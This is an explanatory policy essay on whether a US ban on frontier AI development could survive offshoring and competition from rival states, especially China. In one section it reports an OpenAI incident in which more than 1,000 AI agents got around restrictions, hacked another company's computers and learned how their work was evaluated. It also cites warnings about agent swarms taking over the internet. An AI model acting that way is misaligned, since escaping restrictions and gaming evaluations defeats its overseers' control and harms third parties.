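# Could a National Ban on Frontier AI Development Work? Offshoring, Enforcement and Rival States

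## What a national ban would forbid and where frontier AI is made

A national ban on frontier AI development is a law that forbids work on the most capable general-purpose AI systems within one country's jurisdiction, or pauses it with no fixed end date. "Frontier AI" covers both the best current systems and the work of building their successors. No country has such a ban. Two bills before Congress in 2026 proposed one for the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Either ban could be undermined if companies moved the barred work to another country (offshoring) or if rival states, especially China, continued their own.

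Calls to halt frontier AI development predate the bills. In March 2023, more than 1,000 business leaders and researchers signed an open letter that called on AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop. A later statement, whose signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all domains, though legislators have defined it in different ways.

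### How a frontier model is made

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. The developer starts with random values and feeds in batches of text, code and images. After each batch, the computation adjusts the weights slightly so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment. Later, the model attempts tasks that a machine or a person can grade, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and the computation adjusts the weights to make well-graded outputs more likely. A training run is any computation that produces or improves a model in this way.

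Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. The computing power, or compute, comes from thousands of specialised chips working in parallel. Because these chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's stock of AI chips, bases the conversion on each chip's highest rated speed on 8-bit arithmetic, and warns that real performance varies with the job.

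An H100 chip running at about 40 per cent of its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A training run of 10²⁵ operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) would occupy 10,000 of these chips for about a month, and a run of 10²⁶ would occupy 100,000 for the same time. Developers also use compute for experiments before the main run and for serving the finished model to customers, and the same chips can do all three jobs.

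Some of these ingredients cross borders more easily than others. Weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model or train it further. Some companies publish their weights, and anyone may download these open-weight models. A competitor without the weights can still copy some of a model's ability through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. Researchers and engineers can emigrate, taking unwritten know-how with them. Chips can be carried by plane, but some governments restrict where they may go through export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad. A data centre, the building that houses the chips with their power supply and cooling, stays where it is, but a developer in another city or on another continent can use its chips over the internet by renting compute from a cloud company.

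### Four things a ban can forbid

Legislators can forbid a capability, a stage of development, a type of facility or an amount of computation. Their choice determines which work becomes illegal and how early officials could detect a violation.

The most direct kind of ban forbids a capability. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced on 3 September 2026 and unveiled on 23 September, would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined this as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the later text instead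 requires a system to exceed human performance in most domains or tasks, which would exclude one that only matched it. Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whatever its general ability, and the September summary includes undermining the US government as an example.

Casar also described a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists several of these, including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Stan reports the last of these as a warning sign for officials to watch for rather than something to ban. The difference matters in practice because, on the stricter reading, the law might cover products already on sale, an objection raised in Reason's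 *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

The same bill contains the second form, a pause on advanced development until a regulator exists. The pause would apply to systems whose training took 10²⁵ operations or more, and Casar has stressed that it would not reach all AI systems. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before release. The bill sets no date for any of these steps. The department would need money from Congress and a Senate-confirmed secretary, so a hostile Congress could prolong the pause by leaving the department unfinished.

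Individuals who violated or tried to circumvent either part of the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, explains as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the sponsors justify the legislation partly by arguing that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, but that none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise.

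According to the sponsors' summary, the United States would seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use measures "such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The summary describes only a general policy toward other countries and does not make any particular shipment illegal.

The third form, a halt to building data centres, has a much stricter export clause. Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. From the day of enactment, the bill would bar anyone from starting or continuing to build or upgrade an "artificial intelligence data center". A site of any size would meet that definition if it were used to develop or operate AI models at scale. So would a site with a power capacity above 20 megawatts and the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware.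 The moratorium would last until Congress had passed laws that provide for federal approval of AI products before release, protect workers from displacement, spread the wealth that AI companies generate and shield communities from higher electricity bills and environmental harm. One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly.

The export clause would require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit shipments of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training and running models at scale, to any country without comparable laws. The prohibition would cover semiconductors, computers, networking equipment and storage, including resale between foreign countries and transfers within one. Because the required laws cover union jobs at data centres and local vetoes over construction, probably no country would qualify at first. The export ban would therefore apply to Britain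 and Japan as well as China, even before the United States had passed such laws itself.

The moratorium has two gaps as a ban on frontier AI. First, it leaves existing data centres running, so a company could keep training new models on the chips already installed. Second, the bill creates no criminal offence and sets no fine. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, send written questions, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance. These powers give the Secretary leverage over a builder who needs permits, but they are a much weaker deterrent than 20 years in prison.

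The fourth form, a compute cap, forbids any training run above a set number of operations, or any cluster of chips above a set size. Neither bill contains a permanent cap, though the Sanders–Casar pause would act as a temporary one at 10²⁵ operations. Legislators could choose a different threshold. An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, S. 2938, uses one ten times higher, defining an advanced system as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket. That bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would set up a federal evaluation programme rather than ban development. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced system without disclosing information to the programme, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations.

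An inspector can check whether a training run will exceed a cap on operations by counting chips and hours before it begins, whereas nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists. But operations are only a proxy for ability. As methods improve, smaller runs reach the level that once took larger ones, so a fixed cap gradually stops covering the models it was meant to forbid.

Neither of the two Sanders bills had become law by December 2026. S. 4214 was referred to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the day it was introduced. The superintelligence bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, with President Trump resisting calls for more oversight. If the bills do not pass before this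 Congress ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The two texts are still the most developed models of what an American ban might contain.

### Who has the chips and the developers

How much a national ban could stop depends on what lies within its reach, and the United States is in a unique position because its companies own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns the leading AI chips sold in recent years, using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about five million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total,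 mostly in chips of its own design. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the largest American owners, and their share had been falling.

China's share of the world's AI chips is small, but it still amounts to a large number. If five million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world's compute, the total is near 20 million and China has about one million. That is a hundred times the number needed to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in a month. Chinese companies divide those chips among themselves and need many of them to serve customers, but the figures give no reason to think that they lack the means to train large models.

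Epoch AI also counts chips by owner, not location. An American company's data centre in Ireland or Malaysia counts as American, and chips that a Chinese company rents abroad count for their owner. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI thinks may be significant but too few to close much of the gap.

The developers are similarly concentrated. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American. Their main challengers are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which release many of their models with open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. An American ban would therefore bind these cloud companies as well as the developers. Washington could order them to refuse a forbidden training run even if the developer had moved its headquarters abroad.

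Only an American ban would remove most of the world's leading developers, and the owners of most of its AI compute, from frontier development at once. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, as a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. If it passed, it would disrupt work at the London headquarters of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. But the parent company, most of its chips and many of its researchers are in the United States, so the work could continue within the same company. A French ban would bind Mistral AI, the country's best-known developer, but not the American and Chinese companies at the frontier. Either ban might still set an example for other countries.

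### Four tests of whether a ban works

People who argue over whether a ban would "work" often have different results in mind. Four need separate tests:

1. The domestic test: the forbidden work stops inside the country that passed the law.
2. The offshoring test: the same companies do not resume it abroad, whether by moving their staff, their chips or their spending.
3. The frontier test: the most capable AI in the world arrives later than it would have without the ban.
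4. The rivals test: developers in other states stop too.

A ban can pass some of these tests and fail others. A British ban might pass the domestic test completely and make almost no difference to the frontier. An American ban might lead some researchers to start again in another country and still delay the frontier, because their new firm would have a fraction of the old one's compute.

The frontier test depends on two quantities that are easy to confuse, a country's lead and its rival's catch-up time. The lead is the number of months by which the country's best model reached a given ability before its rival's did, while both were still developing frontier models. Catch-up time is the number of months the rival needs, after the leader stops, to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If the leader is eight months ahead and the rival keeps its old pace, catch-up takes eight months. The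 world's best model does not improve during that time, and afterward the frontier advances at the rival's speed. Catch-up takes longer if the rival had been relying on the leader, by distilling its models or reading its published research. It takes less time if the leader's researchers move to the rival or the leader's weights leak. In each case the ban delays progress at the frontier, and the length of the delay has to be estimated from evidence.

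The rivals test is the most demanding, and some heads of AI companies have made it their condition for supporting a pause or slowdown. According to the findings in S. 4214, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic was in favour of trying to slow down if other countries did. Knowing that others have paused requires verification, the means by which one state checks that another is keeping to an agreed limit. The Sanders–Casar bill would have the new department work with the State Department towards international agreements, but its domestic pause would begin without waiting for them. Casar said that some people, including some in the industry, had objected to that sequence.

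## The case that a ban would move the work abroad and help a rival

Opponents of a national ban argue that the barred companies' work would continue in some country that allows it. They also argue that a country that stopped would lose military and economic ground to one that did not. The second argument could hold even if the first failed, because China has its own developers and does not need any American company to move there.

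### What the opponents were opposing

Some of the best-known statements of this argument were responses to proposals much milder than a ban. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking AI companies to slow down together and accept outside scrutiny. He also wanted democracies to coordinate their safety standards and negotiate with China. President Trump rejected the idea within days. In remarks collected in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), Trump said "Whoever wins AI, wins" and added that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", or using rules to protect established companies from newer ones. Sacks wrote that a company frightened by its own unreleased models could slow down by itself and should "stop pretending you need anyone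 else's permission".

A company that follows that advice and stops alone may lose customers and staff to its competitors, which is a domestic version of the rival problem. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models but largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. Anthropic called for a verifiable way to set the pace of the whole industry, and neither company adopted a formal pause. A national ban would require all American companies to stop at once, which would remove the pressure they put on one another but not the pressure from abroad.

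On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), argued that a ban would "hand Beijing a strategic advantage" because China would carry on regardless (ITIF, 2026). He argued that Americans would give up medical advances and lower costs, while the dangers of advanced AI would remain because someone else would build it.

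Writers at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, have opposed a halt since the open letter of March 2023. AEI's *Stop the AI Pause* (2023) replied to the letter within days. Some of their reasons have little to do with China. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) attributes the calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence to a dislike of the risk and disruption that come with market economies. In *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, Howell (2026) wants the heads of AI companies to find their own solutions instead of passing the problem to politicians. Hal Brands, by contrast, argues in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* that a slowdown is possible, but that Washington would have to make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return.

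### The displacement argument

Newspaper commentators have made this argument against Sanders's data centre moratorium. A halt to construction "would simply shift investment, talent, and innovation elsewhere", according to the Washington Examiner's *A data center moratorium would undermine America’s future*. The Washington Times (2026) pointed to places where companies are already building, including India and the Nordic countries, which have cool weather and cheap electricity. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* favours prohibiting superintelligence itself, but it also warns that American companies could respond to a moratorium by building in the United Arab Emirates or China.

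Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Demand for more capable AI persists after the ban, so anyone who can supply it stands to profit.
2. The necessary people, money and chips can leave the country, or are outside it already.
3. At least one other country has enough electricity and is willing to host the work.
4. The state that passed the ban cannot stop its own companies and citizens from taking part abroad.

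If all four hold, the work resumes elsewhere and the ban costs the country jobs and investment without delaying the frontier.

Demand for frontier AI would very likely persist under a ban. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* makes this point about computing power in general, arguing that slower construction does not reduce demand for it. But a company that moved abroad would also need customers it could legally serve. The Sanders–Casar bill forbids deploying superintelligence as well as developing it, so it would close the American market to a forbidden system wherever the company had built it.

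Researchers and money can cross borders easily, but the export clause in S. 4214 would probably stop a company from shipping its chips to Norway or India. Finding a willing host is also harder than finding a country with data centres, because a government that welcomes an American cloud company's ordinary business might hesitate to shelter work that the United States treats as a serious crime.

The offshoring argument assumes that citizens could take part in the work abroad, which depends on whether the law restricts data centre construction or AI development itself. A moratorium on construction leaves an American company free to pay for a data centre overseas. The Sanders–Casar bill, as Reason reads its text, would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a forbidden system, so an American parent company would risk breaking US law when it sent money to a foreign subsidiary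 to do the work.

The conclusion also depends on the work resuming at close to its old scale. A developer with a tenth of its former chips would take ten times as long to complete the same training run, though more efficient methods would reduce that time. ControlAI gives the example of a model that may have cost about $43,000 to train when it was new. An equivalent now costs about $73, nearly 600 times less. That model was tiny by current standards, and repeating an old result cheaply is easier than producing a new one. Even so, the longer a ban lasted, the less hardware a team that had moved abroad would need to match what the banned companies had achieved before they stopped.

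### The rival argument

The rival argument does not depend on anyone moving. It also has four premises:

1. A rival state continues to develop frontier AI after the leader stops.
2. The rival can reach the leader's final level, and pass it, without the leader's newer work to copy.
3. Better AI brings a military or economic advantage large enough to matter.
4. The state that stopped cannot offset the advantage by other means, such as withholding chips, or by restarting in time.

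Dodge and Hochberg give the most detailed defence of this position in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a July 2026 paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American security think tank. Their argument is against treaties rather than a domestic ban. They contend that China wants international limits because it is behind in both models and hardware and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They also argue that the American government would enforce a treaty on its own companies because its courts require it to, while the Chinese Communist Party could exempt Chinese companies. As precedents, they cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet record on arms control.

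China could not cheat on a unilateral American ban because it would have promised nothing. From the first day, the ban would bind American companies and leave Chinese ones free. In an attack on S. 4214, the Washington Free Beacon calls this "unilateral disarmament". Its article *The Perils of Pausing AI* adds that this is a bad time to stop improving defences because Chinese hackers have already used an openly available AI model against Taiwanese government websites.

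The best evidence that better AI brings a military advantage also comes from cyber security. Dodge and Hochberg cite Anthropic's disclosure in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of software flaws unknown to the programs' makers, across every major operating system and browser. Without such a model, a state's defenders would have trouble finding its own flaws before an attacker did. A ban only on new development would leave today's models available for this work, but they would fall behind a rival's later ones. If the Sanders–Casar ban extends to possession of any system with a "precursor" trait, as Reason argues, the immediate loss would be greater, because the listed traits include the ability to circumvent restrictions and hack into computers.

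The premises about catching up and about countermeasures are less secure, and Dodge and Hochberg's own paper contains some of the evidence against them. They believe that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models. If Chinese developers depend on American models like this, an American halt would lengthen the time they need to catch up. The paper also says that the West and its allies control chokepoints in advanced chips, chipmaking tools and trained staff, and that good policy could preserve these for up to ten years. It recommends denying all of them to China while the United States goes "as quickly as possible". But the United States could also deny them to China during a ban, and the argument that a ban would help a rival then depends on how much progress China could make without them.

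The paper casts doubt on any limit that relies on inspection, arguing that the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign, leaving an inspector nothing to count. (A closing note explains that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this passage, from a conversation with one of the two human authors.) The inspection problem is serious for a treaty limiting how states use AI, but less so for a domestic ban, under which the government would be inspecting companies on its own soil.

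### An early halt as a danger in itself

Some people who think advanced AI could end in catastrophe oppose a unilateral halt on safety grounds. They argue that a country eight months ahead of its nearest rival can, when its models start to look dangerous, spend up to eight months on testing and repairs before the rival catches up. If it stops earlier, it uses up that lead while the models are still fairly safe. When the danger arrives, the two countries are level, and neither can delay without falling behind. People who hold this view often support a binding agreement between states, and compare a unilateral pause to NATO scrapping all its nuclear weapons while Russia and China kept theirs.

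A related concern is who would lead frontier AI development after a ban. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2026) on where the world's data centres will be built argues that a race led by authoritarian governments carries a higher risk of catastrophic accidents, because those governments are more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* makes a narrower objection to S. 4214. It argues that American leverage over other countries is eroding, and that the bill would use up what remains persuading them to adopt American labour and environmental priorities.

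The reserve-of-time argument could fail in three ways. The rival might pull so far ahead that it had more time for caution than anyone has now. It might relax once nobody was chasing it, or slow down because it no longer had a leader to copy. Defenders of the argument consider the first two unlikely. They partly accept the third but reply that the gap would still close and that most of the delay would come early, when it is least useful.

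A harder problem is that a lead protects nobody unless the leader is willing to use it to slow down. Amodei asked for roughly that in September 2026, warning that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. Trump refused. If American governments always refuse, the lead will never be used for this. And if Amodei's timetable is right, a halt in late 2026 would no longer be early.

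### Safety rules are a different proposal

The same speakers often use the rival argument against ordinary regulation. In *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, Liccardo (2026), a Democratic congressman, was responding to Sanders's call for a data centre moratorium, but he also warned that no amount of regulation would stop AI and that slowing innovation would let China write "the rules for the next century". Trump predicted that strong regulation would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Yet in June 2026, as Garekar recounts, the White House used export control law to ban two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cyber security safeguards.

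Safety rules and bans differ largely in how much of a country's lead they use up. If a country is eight months ahead, a testing requirement that delays it by one month leaves it seven months ahead, but a ban that lasts longer than its rival needs to catch up eliminates the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain, but that conclusion cannot apply to a complete halt. ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) opposes a prohibition while supporting incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems.

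### How far the replies reach

The two most developed replies to the rival argument defend regulation, and only parts of them support a ban. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, takes the aim of national advantage as given and asks whether abandoning safety oversight would achieve it. Abiri identifies three assumptions behind that strategy: that a lead lasts, that regulation greatly slows innovation, and that the speed gained is worth more to national security than the safety lost.

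On innovation, Abiri argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, much as environmental standards pushed carmakers toward electric vehicles. That argument doesn't apply to a ban, which stops the regulated activity altogether. Abiri's argument on security is more relevant. If unrestrained development would spread the means to make biological weapons, or produce systems that nobody can control, a country that stops avoids creating those dangers itself, though it remains exposed to the ones its rival creates.

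Abiri cites a 2025 Stanford report in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. That is a good reason not to sacrifice safety for a temporary lead. The implications for a ban depend on whether China closed the gap mainly by copying or through its own discoveries, which would continue after the United States stopped.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, offer evidence that Chinese companies copy American ones. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods quiet, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson also cite Anthropic's account of three Chinese companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges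 from its models. They conclude that the faster America goes, the sooner China follows. If slowing America also slowed China, that would strengthen the case for a ban, but the o1 example only partly supports this, because DeepSeek learned from OpenAI where to look and then had to do much of the engineering itself.

Their other main point is that AI competition has no finish line. Weapons and software spread, so a lead brings only a temporary advantage unless the leader uses it to cripple its rival for good. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern similarly asks supporters of racing what America would do next if it reached human-level AI a year or two before China. This reply does apply to a full ban, because a country that bans development gives up less if a lead is temporary. It also suggests that a country that had fallen behind could later catch up by copying the leader.

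Arbel and Tokson allow for one exception, a system that can improve itself and so might extend its developer's lead faster than anyone could copy it. They doubt this would happen because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power. Evidence since their article appeared in May 2026 has made the exception harder to dismiss. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Reason reports that Casar now wants a "skinny bill" aimed only at self-improvement. It would forbid the kind of work in which a lead is most likely to last, and in which a country could therefore lose the most by stopping first.

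Superintelligence is the one case in which Arbel and Tokson come close to supporting a prohibition. They say that building it before anyone knows how to make it safe would be like "collective suicide". The argument that a ban would help a rival assumes that better AI brings an advantage, but if Arbel and Tokson are right, a country would gain nothing by building superintelligence first. A rival that built it anyway would still be a danger. For the less powerful systems that the Sanders–Casar pause would also cover, Arbel and Tokson recommend "measured pacing" and regard an American lead as worth having.

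## The case that the leading country could stop on its own

A country has a reason to stop even while its rivals continue if it would gain nothing by building superintelligence first. Sanders (2026), in *Pause AI Development NOW*, argues that an AI beyond human control would be "humanity's problem", whichever country had built it. The main example is an incident at OpenAI that became public in July 2026. More than 1,000 AI agents that the company had meant to keep off the internet got around its restrictions, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and hacked into another company's computers to find out how their work was evaluated. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. If developers cannot control the systems they already have, the first country to build a more powerful one may also be the first to lose control of it.

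Sanders and Casar also want a treaty. In May 2026, before talks between Trump and Xi Jinping, Sanders called for progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence in his Senate office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. Casar likened such agreements to those of the Cold War in an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*. The comparison fits a treaty better than a domestic halt, since the main Cold War arms control treaties bound both superpowers at once. But neither sponsor would delay an American halt until China agreed. In a statement quoted by Stan, Sanders said that anyone racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease off the accelerator. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the bill's supporters include a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking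 for the company. Their support is evidence of alarm inside the industry, but it is not evidence that a halt in one country would work.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) want a worldwide halt that could last for decades. The institute, a Californian nonprofit, expects superintelligence to end in human extinction if developers build it soon. Because a worldwide halt is hard to negotiate, Barnett and Scher suggest that the United States might find it easiest to stop at home first and use its lead to seek an agreement. This would work only if the lead were large. Otherwise, China would probably have to stop at the same time. They also think a domestic halt is unlikely to be stable for long, since other countries would eventually build dangerous systems of their own.

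### How one country's halt could slow the others

The argument starts from the fact that one government has jurisdiction over most of the world's leading AI developers and most of its AI compute. That government can use its power over exports, money and citizens to keep the work from moving abroad. However, Barnett and Scher note that American AI companies already use foreign subsidiaries and contractors to get around rules and taxes.

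Barnett and Scher argue that Washington could use the months before a rival caught up to negotiate and develop verification methods, whereas governments usually try to protect a lead. Critics would rather save those months until the models look dangerous, but the leading country may not recognise when that happens. Sanders quotes Ajeya Cotra, an independent investigator of the OpenAI incident, who was not sure there would be another warning before it was too late.

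Followers also learn from the leader. ControlAI lists several ways American companies have passed on their work, including research papers, employees who leave for Chinese companies, and public access to models, which Chinese developers have used for distillation. After a halt, there would be less and less new work to pass on. A Chinese company could still learn from what the Americans had already released, so a halt would slow it less while it was catching up than after it had drawn level, when it would have nobody left to copy.

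Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, describes China's strategy as "fast follow", which means staying a year or two behind in models, obtaining American techniques and chips where it can, and aiming to win by using AI more widely in industry and weapons. A country with that plan would have little to follow if the leading country stopped. But Alexander's description rests largely on private conversations, and it does not fit every Chinese company. ControlAI points out that Alibaba openly pursues superintelligence.

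A halt would also remove one of a rival's reasons to race, the fear that the leader will get superintelligence first and use it against everyone else. Barnett and Scher call a domestic halt "a clear and costly signal" that the United States takes the danger seriously. It would be more believable than a statement of concern, because a government that secretly planned to race would be unlikely to shut down its own leading companies. But it would also give the rival a chance to take the lead. Beijing's response would depend partly on whether its leaders saw superintelligence mainly as a danger or as a prize.

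Finally, a government that has misjudged its rival can lift the ban. On this argument, stopping by mistake is safer than continuing by mistake, because the release of an uncontrollable AI may be impossible to undo.

Analysts can test much of this by counting chips, comparing the release dates of American and Chinese models, and studying how often Chinese developers have found new methods on their own. Claims about Beijing's motives are harder to test because they concern a choice Chinese leaders have not yet had to make.

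Other disagreements are about which risks to accept, and better measurements of the lead would not settle them. Suppose two people agree that the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if America races on, and 15 per cent if it halts and China reaches superintelligence a year later with better safety methods to draw on. One might accept a Chinese lead in exchange for that five-point reduction. The other might refuse because they consider Chinese dominance nearly as bad as the catastrophe.

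### Banning superintelligence or limiting data centres

ControlAI agrees that a country should ban superintelligence without waiting for others, but it opposes unilateral limits on what it calls "precursors", including chips and today's AI systems. A government loses nothing by giving up a system that could stage a coup against it, but armies, scientists and software companies use the precursors. ControlAI would limit precursors only through international agreements that take effect once enough countries have joined.

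ControlAI argues that a data centre moratorium would give up useful precursors to superintelligence without preventing superintelligence itself. Companies could spend the money on better algorithms and run the results in their existing data centres. They could also build abroad. ControlAI cites a New Yorker report that Greg Brockman, now president of OpenAI, suggested in the company's early days that OpenAI could start a bidding war among world powers, including China and Russia. Foreign developers would also be free to continue.

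The export clause in S. 4214 weakens the objection about building abroad. The bill's sponsors call it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, but the objections about algorithms and existing data centres still hold.

ControlAI's alternative is difficult to enforce for a different reason. If developers ever reach superintelligence, it will be by improving its precursors, and nobody knows in advance which improvement will produce it. A ban on superintelligence alone might therefore take effect too late. A wider ban, like the Sanders–Casar pause, would apply earlier but would also stop some of the useful work that ControlAI wants to protect. ControlAI does not think one country's ban would be enough. It wants a worldwide prohibition with mutual inspection, and penalties such as sanctions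 and trade embargoes for states that violate it.

### Stopping for good or gaining a year or two

Delaying frontier AI development by a year or two is a much easier aim for a national ban than stopping it permanently. For a delay, offshoring would only have to be slow, and rivals could go on racing as long as they took time to catch up. A permanent ban would have to keep working while methods improved and rivals learned to manage without the leader. Even Barnett and Scher do not expect a ban to do that.

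Suppose the leader stops when it is eight months ahead and its rival, with less to copy, needs twelve months to reach the same level. The frontier does not advance for a year. If the rival then advances at half the leader's old pace, it takes another year to make the progress the leader would have made in six months. Two years after the halt, the world has the AI it would otherwise have had after six months, a delay of eighteen months. If the rival instead matches the leader's old pace, the delay stays at twelve months.

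Some people who reject a permanent ban would accept a temporary one. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has called for an American AI agency since 2023. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he calls a permanent, unilateral ban "a guarantee of leaving the US behind" but allows that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years.

A delay is valuable only if somebody uses it well. Sanders had quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the OpenAI incident as a warning, but Patel responded by asking "Pause to do what?" He argued that a halt could make an AI takeover more likely, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). Barnett and Scher would use the time for diplomacy and verification. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposes slowing progress rather than halting it, so that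 safety work can keep up with what models can do. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports the objection that his proposed legislation would still allow dangerous progress.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argues that the probability of an AI disaster depends on how people build AI, rather than being fixed. If so, a halt that prevented researchers from studying powerful models would waste much of the time it gained. The Sanders–Casar pause would stop new development but leave existing models available for study, unless the ban on precursor traits covered them. Some safety researchers also think that three months of extra care would leave the danger high, while two or three years of good work would reduce it substantially.

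### The cost of rules and the cost of a ban

Alexander argues that America has ten times as much compute as China, worth one to two years of progress, and that safety rules would not eliminate this lead. Testing a model for dangerous abilities might cost a company $25 million, a thousandth of Alexander's low estimate of the cost of training GPT-6. People at AI companies suggested that delays and staff time would raise the cost of the rules to about 1 per cent of the training cost. Stricter future rules might add another 1 per cent. An American company that could have trained a model ten times larger than China's best could then train one about 9.8 times larger.

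A ban forbids the training run, so this calculation does not measure what the country would lose by imposing one. Alexander notes that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one. But the point that America's lead comes mainly from its chips still applies. A halt uses up the lead in models but does not take away the chips. If the United States resumed after a year, it could still have most of the compute advantage that had put it ahead, provided that it had kept building data centres and kept its best chips out of China.

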